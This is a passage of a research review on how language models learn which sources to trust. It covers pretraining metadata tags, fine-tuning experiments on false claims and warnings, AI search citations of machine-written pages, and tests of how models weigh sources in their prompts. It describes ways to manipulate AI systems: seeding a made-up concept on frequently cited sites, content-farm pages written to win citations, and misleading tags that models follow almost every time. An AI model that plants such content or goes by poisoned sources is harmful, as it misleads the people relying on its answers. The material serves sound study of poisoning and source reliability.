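Models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. Higuchi and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found that after five symbols these models identified the grammar no better than chance, while a model trained without tags often identified it. The difference largely disappeared with longer prompts. A short question to a chatbot also gives few clues about what kind of source the answer should resemble, so a model that relied on tags in training may do worse on it.

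At least one released model has been trained with such tags. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, the developers put a tag before each pretraining text giving its content type, language, subject area and source. At first they scored the model's predictions of the tag, but they stopped once they thought it had learned to use the tag. Their stated aim was to make text easier to predict and training faster, which is different from teaching the model which sources to believe.

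### Faster learning and calibrated trust

Gao and colleagues conclude that MeCo's tags help mainly by grouping related documents. They tested whether the names of the sites matter by replacing each name with a random string, always the same one for the same site, and the model's average score was still 56.7 percent. Replacing the names with short topic labels gave 56.6. The random strings don't rule out that the model learned about reliability, because it could have learned during training that the string for Wikipedia marks more accurate text than the string for an anonymous message board. But a topic label such as "technology leader biography" covers good and bad sources alike, and it helped about as much.

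*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) compared more kinds of tag. Its scores are averages over nine tests, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Tag before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, rounded to one of three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, in steps of a tenth | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from 576 fixed combinations | 46.7% |
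| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens with no set meaning | 47.1% |

Detailed quality scores saved about as much training data as addresses did, while coarse ones saved none. Like the quality filters described earlier, these scores rate educational value, not accuracy. The last row is even harder to explain as the model learning which sources to trust, because the five tokens were the same on every document and carried no information about sources. Using the address and the detailed quality score together sped up early training, but the final result was about the same as with no tag, although two signals of reliability would normally be more useful than one.

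A model can also learn to predict what a source will publish without learning whether the source is right. Suppose ten pages date a village bridge. Three are on the county archive's site and give 1878, the correct year, while seven are on content farms that copied a historian's typing error and give 1887. A model trained without tags that predicts these pages as well as possible would give 1887 a probability of 70 percent. With tags, it could learn to expect 1878 after the archive's address and 1887 after a content farm's. Both predictions would match the pages well, but they wouldn't indicate which date is correct. For an untagged page, the best prediction would still give 1887 a probability of 70 percent.

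The tags do give developers some control over a model's answers. On a common-sense test without worked examples, Gao and colleagues' model scored 53.6 percent when the prompt began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. It scored 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site and 54.7 percent with no address. Addresses the researchers invented to suit each test raised the average score over ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 percent. A site that doesn't exist has no record of accuracy, so the model must have been responding to what the address suggests about the text that follows.

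One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, comes closer to measuring accuracy, because its questions can prompt a model to repeat popular falsehoods. The MeCo model scored 38.5 percent on it and the ordinary model 35.2. But an ordinary model trained on pages that a quality classifier had selected scored 37.8. With at most 1,000 questions, chance could plausibly produce differences of this size.

Measuring calibrated trust requires sources of known accuracy and questions on which those sources disagree. A few small experiments have this design.

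### Learning whom to believe

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) reported the result that did most to inspire work on web addresses. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Putting one special token before every useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two, although nobody had told the model what the token meant. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss was only a factor of 1.3 even without the token, so tags probably help most with less common facts.

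The token marked text that was worth storing, but the junk text wasn't false. A later study points out that "useful" here depends on how often documents about a subject recur, whereas a reliable source is one that other evidence confirms. The experiment shows that a model can learn to give some sources more of its limited capacity, but not that it can learn to disbelieve the others.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested how a model handles conflicting sources. They invented 60 chatbots and wrote training data in which two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, which agreed with one outlet or the other. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data, they asked it what the remaining 20 chatbots do. The model could only tell which description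 to prefer from how well each outlet had matched the unattributed descriptions of the first 40.

| How often TechNews was right | How often BusinessNews was right | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which outlet to follow, but its answers don't show whether its trust was calibrated. If TechNews is right 75 percent of the time and the model must pick one answer, it should pick the TechNews answer every time, and 92 percent is close to that. Calibration depends on whether the model also gives that answer a probability of about 75 percent, which the test didn't measure. The test also only required the model to recall a description. Early results were inconclusive when the model had to behave the way the more reliable outlet had described.

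### One experiment step by step

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a source's track record changes how much a model learns from that source's next statement. The experiments used a version of Pythia, an open model, with 2.8 billion weights.

1. They collected facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, or aliases. Cleopatra, for example, might become "xyz".
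2. They wrote short definitions that link an alias to a name. Each definition starts with one of two meaningless six-letter tags, which play the part of two sources.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these definitions and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers. If one identifies xyz as Cleopatra, a separate document asks what xyz did and answers "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fit. One might identify abc as Socrates, while the answers place abc in the United Kingdom.
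4. They then fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This time there were no questions and answers, so only the tag hinted at whether a definition was right.
5. Finally, they asked questions about the new aliases and counted how often the answers matched the definitions.

The model correctly answered more questions about aliases introduced with the reliable tag than about those introduced with the unreliable one. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, each with newly generated tags. The tags were random strings, so any difference must come from the first round of fine-tuning. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so it had evidently memorized the unreliable tag's statements too, but used them less when answering questions.

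The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model would learn later. One possible mechanism involves gradients, the lists of weight changes that would most quickly increase a text's loss (its prediction error). After one small training step on a definition,

change in the answer's loss ≈ −η · (*g*₁ · *g*₂),

where η is the step size, *g*₁ is the definition's gradient and *g*₂ is the answer's. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so learning the definition also improves the answer. Even before the model had seen any of the new definitions, this alignment was stronger for the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard alignment as part of the explanation but don't know what causes it.

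The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the model's internal activity while it answered. In the standard setup, the classifiers could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. The source therefore seems to have mattered when the model learned the definition, and the model probably wasn't recalling the source and weighing its reliability as it answered. If large models work the same way, a developer who discovers that a source was unreliable couldn't simply instruct the trained model to discount it.

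Several results suggest caution. When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better with definitions that had a third, unfamiliar tag than with those that had the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps the model had learned to distrust one source more than to trust the other. The unfamiliar tag's advantage disappeared when they combined the two rounds of fine-tuning. The main effect also became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, weakened as the batch size grew, and depended on the name coming last in the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their data as toy datasets and leave realistic training text to future work.

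### When a trusted tag is wrong

A model can learn to ignore other evidence when a tag is nearly always right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on definitions marked with either a reliable or an unreliable tag. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though separate questions and answers contradicted the false definitions. The tag made no difference when both tags were right half of the time.

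Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, found a stronger version of the problem in newer models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 16 percent for models fine-tuned without the notes. The nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well as "Reward". Two models that were told to ignore the note still followed it on 97 and 100 percent of questions.

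Without any notes, the models still answered 72 to 78 percent of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The models relied more on a note if it had been right more often in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced note 95 percent of the time if the note had always been right in training, but only 5 percent if it had been right half the time.

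The experiment shows what could happen if a system keeps source tags when it answers and one of them is misleading. It doesn't show how a model learns claims from tagged documents, because the notes appear in the question itself. The local news site that reports football scores accurately and then smears a candidate for mayor would be well placed to exploit a model trained this way. Jia and Wu recommend moving or removing each tag while keeping the question the same, to see how much the tag affects the answer.

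### The lack of tests at scale

No published experiment seems to have combined large-scale pretraining, real web addresses and sources of known accuracy. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how language models judge sources, describes the existing models trained with document tags as "small proofs of concept that lack modern post-training" and predicts that larger ones will be better at telling sources apart. A model trained without tags has to rely mainly on superficial differences in style, which language models can now easily imitate.

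The closest later test, *MAPLE* (2026), concerns geography. Researchers pretrained models on news text with each article's provenance attached, which gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond adding the same information to the prompt. The web address probably helped most, because it often identifies the country and the outlet. But location-dependent questions can have several valid answers. A model can give a British reader the British emergency number by matching the answer to the place, without having to reject anything false.

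The researchers suggest using the same method for publication dates and types of source. The method could also test trust if one competing answer were true and the other false, and each source's record were the only clue to which was true.

### Warnings in the documents

A more direct approach is to write the warning into the document, but there is strong evidence against relying on this. *Negation Neglect*, a study from May 2026, fine-tuned models on documents that called fabricated claims false. The rate at which the models treated those claims as true rose from 2.5 to 88.6 percent.

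*Believe It or Not* had reported a similar problem in October 2025. For each false claim, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 documents supporting the claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. In some runs, every supporting document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In others, a longer notice also identified the false parts.

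The notices reduced the model's belief only in what the researchers call egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on claims that merely sounded technical, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, or on plausible claims about recent events. A more conspicuous notice, announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better. But when the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily found the notice and identified the documents as false.

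The researchers also rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, convincing but invented ones, or none, and the model believed the claims about equally in each case. This suggests that citing a respected institution does little to make a model believe a claim when thousands of documents agree, though the experiment didn't test sources that the text openly describes as unreliable. The original model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written but still came to believe them.

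A short negation inside the sentence may work somewhat better. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first round of fine-tuning. When they asked for a person's name, the model's answers showed that it had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. This advantage disappeared when they asked about something that follows from the name, such as the country where the person lived, so even with ordinary wording the model had only partly learned what "not" implies.

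One instruction in *Believe It or Not* did keep the model from believing the false claims in its training documents. The researchers turned the documents into conversations, each beginning with a note that the following facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. Once they removed the note, the model no longer accepted the claims. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. The researchers suspect that training on conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers.

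In their standard method, each document began with a neutral tag that the training algorithm did not score. The tag made the finished model less likely to mention the false claim in unrelated conversations, but it barely reduced the model's belief in the claim when someone asked about it. Other tags may also change what a model talks about without much effect on what it believes.

### Why tags and warnings might work differently

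These results may be compatible, because the two kinds of experiment differ in how much separating true statements from false ones helps the model predict its training documents. In the experiments with reliable and unreliable sources, other documents confirmed one source and contradicted the other, so the model predicted those documents better if it relied on the reliable source and worse if it relied on the unreliable one. In the warning experiments, the model was trained on thousands of documents that repeated the claim and few or none that would be harder to predict if it treated the claim as true.

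A document might read, "The next sentence is false. The bridge opened in 1887." The training algorithm scores the prediction of "1887" like any other. The model can improve that prediction by linking the bridge with 1887 in general or only after a warning. If every document about the bridge carries the warning, both links predict the documents equally well, and the general link may be easier to learn. If other documents give 1878 without a warning, the general link makes those documents harder to predict.

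This would also explain the exceptions. Much of what the model has already learned conflicts with an inverse cube law of gravity, and a chatbot's earlier training gives it practice at separating answers given in a role from its normal answers.

That account is an interpretation, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The web contains many articles that repeat a rumor to refute it, so pretraining should already have taught models that such warnings predict falsehood. Some of the plausible claims also contradicted news the model had probably seen in pretraining, yet the notices did not keep it from learning the claims as true. Perhaps a model can handle a warning correctly in a prompt, but this ability does not affect how training changes its weights. Repetition could also be the cause, since 40,000 documents about one claim could overwhelm a signal that matters when a claim appears only a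 few times.

A direct test would train three groups of models on several thousand invented claims, half of them with a warning. The first group would also train on separate questions and answers showing that the claims with warnings are false and the others true. The second would get questions and answers in which the warnings had nothing to do with truth, and the third would get none. All three would then train on new claims with warnings and no further evidence.

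If evidence makes a warning work, the first group should believe the new claims least. If all three groups believe them equally, the interpretation is wrong or the effect is too weak to matter. Varying the number of documents per claim from one to several thousand would show how much repetition affects belief. Replacing the warning with a random string would show whether its wording matters.

A test for the web would use real addresses and a model pretrained from scratch. Researchers could add invented facts to the pages of sites that are right 60, 75 and 90 percent of the time, have the sites contradict each other on some questions, and remove the addresses at the end of training. The model's trust would be calibrated if the probability it gave each site's claims matched how often that site was right.

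### Tagging machine text

When a detector flags a page, a developer could put a tag such as "machine-written" in front of it instead of deleting it. This would keep the page's content and could also improve the model's style. Beginning a prompt with Wikipedia's address made Gao and colleagues' model much less likely to produce offensive text, and beginning one with a tag for human writing might similarly steer a model away from the phrasing of older chatbots.

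Such a tag would probably do little for accuracy. In the earlier example with invented error rates, flagged pages were right about 71 percent of the time and unflagged pages about 79 percent. Berglund and colleagues' model had a much easier task, because its outlets were either equally reliable or at least as far apart as 75 and 25 percent. A model that learned to treat flagged and unflagged pages almost alike would be behaving correctly, since the tag would be such a weak indicator of truth.

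An address is more informative than a machine-text tag, because it can separate a careful publisher that sometimes uses a language model from a careless one that rarely does. But in the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, about a third of the text came from sites with no more than roughly 100 documents each, and few of those sites would offer enough checkable claims on any one subject for a model to learn how reliable they are. Adding a machine-text tag might help a little with small sites by pooling evidence from many similar ones. However, adding a second tag to the address has brought no lasting benefit so far, and in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, combining an address with a coarse quality score did worse than using no tag.

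Labels in a page's text are less promising. European law now requires some publishers to label machine-written articles, and a crawler may save the label with the article. A model could learn from many such labels what machine-written text looks like. But if explicit statements that a document is false barely reduce a model's belief in plausible claims, a notice that software wrote the document is unlikely to make the model more careful about the document's claims.

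People can also game tags. A page's author can't easily fake the address a crawler records, but can post a comment on a respected site, and the comment would carry that site's tag. Someone who wants to avoid a machine-text tag can keep rewording a page until the detector no longer flags it.

Neither kind of tag solves the problem of copies. If a content farm posts a different paraphrase of the historian's article on each of two hundred sites, the model sees two hundred addresses that all seem to confirm that the bridge opened in 1887. A tag identifying their common origin might help, since a model can learn which documents belong together even from random strings, but developers would first have to trace that origin.

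## Which pages AI search systems retrieve and cite

When a model searches the web, it can weigh only the sources that earlier steps put in its prompt. A reliable page that those steps leave out has no influence on the answer.

### From question to citation

The first step is deciding whether to search at all. Most of ChatGPT's answers to free, logged-out users involve no search, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*. When a system does search, it typically works like this:

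1. The model turns the question into several search queries.
2. A search engine looks for matching pages in its index, a stored collection of pages. A page missing from the index cannot appear.
3. A ranking program orders the matches.
4. The system puts text from the highest-ranked pages into the prompt.
5. The model writes its answer and cites some of those pages.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) measured several of these steps. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about US home internet over 90 days and collected 396,188 citations. They then asked the questions again through OpenAI's developer API, which reports the model's search queries and the pages they return.

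ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question. It added the current year to 23 percent of them and a brand to 28 percent, even though the user had not mentioned the brand. It wrote new queries every time, so two runs on the same day had 15 percent of their cited pages in common. Its searches returned an average of 26 pages per question, and it cited three of them. It cited 44 percent of the pages ranked first but 3.5 percent of those ranked 11th to 20th, and it cited only pages that its searches had returned.

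Training also influences what the model searches for. Chen and Koudas asked the same model, without search, which brands it would recommend. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67 percent of cases when the model had recommended it, and in 11 percent when it had not. A company that is prominent in the training data therefore has an advantage before the search begins.

The systems also rely on different kinds of sources. Internet providers' own websites received 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations, while third parties such as Reddit received 83 percent of Gemini's. Someone asking which provider is most reliable would get mostly the providers' own claims from ChatGPT and mostly other people's claims from Gemini.

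These results come from small models and commercial questions, and the API may not behave like the ChatGPT website. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the API's citations matched ChatGPT's more often by site than by exact page. A citation also doesn't guarantee that the page supports the answer. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the cited sources didn't support one in nine claims in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results.

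### How many cited pages are machine-written

Allaham and Diakopoulos (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search systems. They used the systems' public websites instead of the APIs and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, and the detector Pangram classified 16 percent of those as machine-written.

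Druck and Smith report much higher figures for ChatGPT in *RAG Collapse* (2026). They work at the marketing firm Graphite. Most of their questions asked for the best product, business or place of some kind. They used a different detector, GPTZero, and also counted pages it labeled as a mix of human and machine writing.

| System | Questions | Detector | Cited pages judged machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
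| Copilot | Politics, health, environment | Pangram | 27.8% |
| Gemini | Politics, health, environment | Pangram | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | Politics, health, environment | Pangram | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | Politics, health, environment | Pangram | 7.3% |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | Mostly "best" questions | GPTZero | 38.9% |
| ChatGPT, June 2026 | Mostly "best" questions | GPTZero | 42.7% |

ChatGPT's 7.3 percent is a share of all the pages it cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. If they could extract text from the same share of ChatGPT's cited pages as of the whole sample, the figure for readable pages would be about 10 percent. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap between the two audits, since marketers have good reason to mass-produce pages about the best mattress. On Druck and Smith's more general questions, such as how to improve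 a personal brand, the June share was 27.5 percent. The rise Druck and Smith found from January to June is better evidence of a trend than any comparison between audits, because they used the same questions and the same brand of detector in both months.

In the four-system audit, machine-written pages came mostly from sites that the systems rarely cite. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 24 percent of all citations but supplied 3 percent of the machine-written pages. Most domains appeared just once, so it would be hard to build a record of accuracy for them, even though such a record would be most useful for these sites.

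The 16 percent figure also depends on the detector's accuracy. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news. If all the articles were machine-written, Pangram missed 31 percent. GPTZero missed about as many, but the two detectors disagreed on 19 articles. If Pangram missed machine-written cited pages at the same rate and almost never flagged human-written ones, the true share would be about 23 percent.

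Even 23 percent is below the 33 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages across the web. Search may therefore exclude some machine-written text, perhaps because it favors well-linked sites, where such text is rarer. Neither audit checked whether the machine-written pages were accurate.

### Writing for AI search

Publishers now design pages to earn citations from AI systems, a practice called generative engine optimization. Consultants often recommend adding FAQ blocks, summary boxes, author details and schema.org markup, which labels a page's contents for software. Chen and Koudas compared pages with and without these features, first across all websites and then within the same website.

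| Feature | Extra citations, across websites | Extra citations, within a website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author details | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences between pages on the same website was statistically significant. The features seem to help when different websites are compared because heavily cited sites use them more. For example, FAQ blocks appeared on 43 percent of pages in the most-cited quarter of sites and 23 percent in the least-cited quarter.

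Matching the question's wording seemed to help pages get cited. Among pages on the same website, those whose best-matching paragraph fit the questions one standard deviation better received 15.5 percent more citations, and a title that matched one standard deviation better went with 14.1 percent more. But page features together explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among a site's pages, while how often ChatGPT's searches returned a page and how high they ranked it explained 32 percent.

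A page is no more likely to be accurate because it matches the question. The county archive might record the opening of a village bridge under "Highways committee minutes, 1878", while a content farm can publish the wrong year under the title "When did the village bridge open?" With a language model, the content farm can easily do this for thousands of questions.

Some brands publish machine-written "best" lists with themselves in first place, according to Allaham and Diakopoulos. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that pages with "best" or "top" in their web addresses made up 16.6 percent of two million ChatGPT citations between November 2025 and February 2026. Citations of such pages fell by 30 percent from December to January, possibly because OpenAI changed how its system treats them.

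In another test, researchers made up a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that four tools cited it within a week, but that posts on other topics mostly failed. A made-up term has no competing pages, which may explain the difference. The Pravda network exploits the same lack of competing pages with its false stories.

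### Whether rankers prefer machine text

Neural retrievers turn questions and passages into vectors and rank the passages by how well the vectors match. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers often rank a machine-written passage above a human-written one with a similar meaning. If the finding held for the whole web, machine-written text would gain readers through its style alone. One explanation, proposed in *Perplexity Trap* (2025), is that these retrievers overrate predictable text.

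*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found no such bias in a preliminary test of language models that judge whether a result is relevant. Search companies use such judges to evaluate their systems, so the result is somewhat reassuring. But it doesn't contradict the 2024 finding, because the test didn't include the retrievers themselves.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a more direct test. They took 14 collections in which human passages have machine-written counterparts with the same meaning, and looked at the top five results from 13 retrievers. The result at rank *i* gets a weight of

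1 / log₂(1 + *i*),

so the first counts 1, the second 0.63 and the fifth 0.39. The score is the total weight of human passages minus that of machine passages, divided by the weight of all five. If machine passages rank first, third and fifth and human ones second and fourth, the score is −0.28.

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on examples that people had marked as relevant to a question. All five scored below zero on every collection, favoring machine text, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight had mixed results, and some clearly favored human text. When the researchers gave three of these eight the same kind of training, all shifted toward machine text. One went from +0.384 to −0.053 on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions and passages.

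Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for machine text to the training examples. Passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest, as does machine text, so a retriever can learn to treat the style as a sign of relevance. Predictability alone can't explain much of the preference, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about −0.03. The preference persisted when the researchers lengthened the machine passages, which had often been shorter than the human ones. It weakened when they removed the learned style component from the retrievers' vectors.

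The effect therefore seems real for one kind of retriever, but it comes from training and developers can reduce it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether commercial rankers have it. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* reports almost no correlation (0.017) between the machine-written share of a page and its position among the citations in Google's AI Overviews. This is evidence against a strong preference at Google, though the pages also differed in content.

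Machine text can also rank well for reasons other than style. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took the top ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 machine-written articles per question. By the end, machine text made up 67 percent of the pool but about 80 percent of the top ten results. This happened both with a language model as the ranker and with BM25, an older formula that matches keywords and does not measure fluency.

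But the researchers had told the article-writing model to work in keywords from the original pages, and its articles contained the correct answer more often than those pages did (67 percent against 52). A ranker that ignored style might also have ranked them above those pages. The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, but the sources were less independent, because the model had built its 20 articles from the same ten pages and they added no new evidence.

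In a second version, the model wrote misleading articles without using the original pages. When these articles made up 67 percent of the pool, they took 19 percent of the top ten places with BM25 as the ranker and about 0.1 percent with the language model as the ranker. A better ranker can evidently keep out some bad machine text while letting useful machine text through, which a rule based only on whether a machine wrote the text could not do.

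### Approved lists, authority, links and copies

The strictest remedy is to search only approved sources. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested this in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026). Their test was at Evrópuvefur, a public service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. Before a referendum on resuming membership talks, a Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles that the service had vetted and once using the open web. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs assessed 449 of the answers.

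The web answers addressed the question in 91.5 percent of reviews, compared with 48.5 percent for the curated answers. However, reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35 percent of the web answers. They flagged sources in 6 percent of the curated answers, but the two rates are not comparable because reviewers could flag curated sources only as outdated.

A maintained collection would probably lose less coverage, since these articles dated from 2011 to 2013. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87 percent of those based on the curated articles publishable with minor edits, against 72 percent of those based on web search. The model's answers also usually indicated when the articles lacked the information. A service could try its own collection first and search the web only when the collection lacks the answer.

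Asking the model to prefer certain sites affects its citations much less than restricting its search. Listing trusted domains in the prompt raised their share of citations only from 12 to 21 percent. The web answers never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, so an open search can miss good sources in addition to returning bad ones.

Authority scores can favor better sources while keeping coverage wide. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed with the Chinese search company Baidu. Its older authority score depended only on the type of site, such as a government or company website, whatever the question. The newer score comes much closer to measuring source reliability because it considers whether the source has the expertise or first-hand access needed for the particular information. The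 system also checks whether the information is current and whether other evidence supports it. The researchers report that these upgrades improved both the retrieved material and the answers.

Ranking by links is simpler but favors popularity. Chen and Koudas found that a page with one standard deviation more websites linking to it received 22.7 percent more citations than other pages on its site, mostly from Gemini. They measured the links after the citations, so the citations may have helped attract the links. Giving links more weight would probably reduce the amount of machine text, but it would probably also make the county archive rank lower. Google's earlier work on Knowledge-Based Trust also found that link scores are a poor indicator of accuracy.

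None of these scores stops one claim from filling several places in the prompt. The Baidu system removes information that overlaps between documents. This helps with rewrites but can also discard independent confirmation, as can a limit on pages per claim in training. A better method would group pages by origin, keep one from each group, and tell the model how many groups agree.

Grouping pages that share a source is difficult because it can be hard to tell where a rewritten page came from, but it should be easier for search results than for a training corpus. The 26 pages that ChatGPT retrieves for a typical question make only 325 pairs, so a search system could compare them far more carefully than a developer could compare billions of pages.

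## How a model weighs the sources in front of it

After a search system puts pages into the prompt, the model still has to choose which claims to accept. A page may contradict what the model learned in training, for example by giving the wrong date for a famous battle. Or two pages may contradict each other about something the model never learned, such as the year a village bridge opened. Tests of both kinds of conflict show that models often have more information about which sources are reliable than their answers reflect.

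### When a page contradicts what the model learned

By Bayes' rule, a model that is already confident of an answer should need strong evidence to change it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this on twelve models in more than ten million trials. They first measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer to a question. Then they showed it a message proposing one answer, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (it is 127), and measured the probabilities again. They describe the change with the formula

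odds after the message = (odds before the message)^*w* × strength of the message,

where *w* is the weight the model gives to its original view. Bayes' rule requires a *w* of 1. On arithmetic questions, every model they measured had a *w* between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model favors 127 over 137 by 20 to 1, and the calculator's report multiplies the odds of 137 by 10. With a *w* of 1, the model would still favor 127 by 2 to 1. With a *w* of 0.4, the original odds shrink to 3.3 to 1, so after the report the model would favor 137 by 3 to 1. *w* was lower when the same value came from a tool than when it came from a user. That may matter for web search, since search results also reach a model through a tool.

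In logic problems, models also adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

Kawada and Kellis found that a message was more persuasive when it proposed something the model already considered likely, including the model's own typical mistakes. Those mistakes lowered accuracy more than random errors at the same rate. This is a particular problem with machine text because models tend to share mistakes. If a page written by one model contains a common misconception and another model retrieves it, the second model may accept it more easily than it would accept a person's unusual error. Kawada and Kellis did not test web pages, so the size of this effect in search is unknown.

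Developers can use instructions to influence how much a model relies on documents or on its own knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (2026) changed one statement in a document so that it supported a wrong answer, then tested fifteen systems. Telling the systems to put documents first, instead of letting them rely on their own knowledge, raised the study's measure of misled answers by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. But telling a model to trust its own knowledge would fail whenever that knowledge is out of date. Neither fixed preference works in both situations, so the model needs some way to judge the document.

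### How Learn2Discern works

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) presents Learn2Discern, a test of whether models change their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The researchers built it from 4,248 questions with numeric answers, drawn from trivia collections, real search queries, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. They paired the questions with 132 news sites, choosing equal numbers at each of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. Each site's reliability score combines ratings from several outside organizations.

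Each trial has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a model the question and record its first answer.
2. They multiply the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to produce a claim.
3. They tell the model that one of the news sites said the answer is this claim, and ask what it thinks now.
4. They record the new answer.

Suppose the true answer is 60 and the model first answers 50. The researchers attribute the claim "120" to a news site, and the model changes its answer to 85. The size of the update is 35. To measure whether the claim was worth following, they compare its distance from the truth with that of the first answer:

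improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth| = |50 − 60| − |120 − 60| = −50.

The claim is 50 further from the truth than the model's own answer, so the model should have moved very little. If the claim had been 60, the improvement would have been +10, and the model would have been right to adopt it.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between update size and the site's reliability. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between update size and the improvement. Both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The researchers also counted how often a model kept a correct first answer when shown a false claim.

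### What Learn2Discern found

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, updates were barely correlated with reliability (0.03) and only slightly more with popularity (0.07). The researchers suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
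| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |

Newer models were generally better at judging whether a claim was true, but not at judging its source. Larger models had significantly higher source discernment than smaller ones in two of four comparisons, but no model scored above 0.06. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect an implausible claim, while judging a news site requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

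To find out where the problem lies, the researchers had the models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside scores, so the models knew something about the sites but misjudged many of them. Their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also applied their own judgment inconsistently. The updates correlated at only 0.089 with the outside scores.

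The 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings guided the answers, because the models had already seen the claim when they rated the site. A model that found a claim absurd could rate the site low and ignore the claim, even if the site's reputation played no part.

Models made more good updates relative to bad ones on question sets where their first answers were more accurate (correlation 0.58). This is discouraging for web search, which people often add to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, because these models tended to use outside claims worse on subjects they knew less about.

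### How far to trust the near-zero scores

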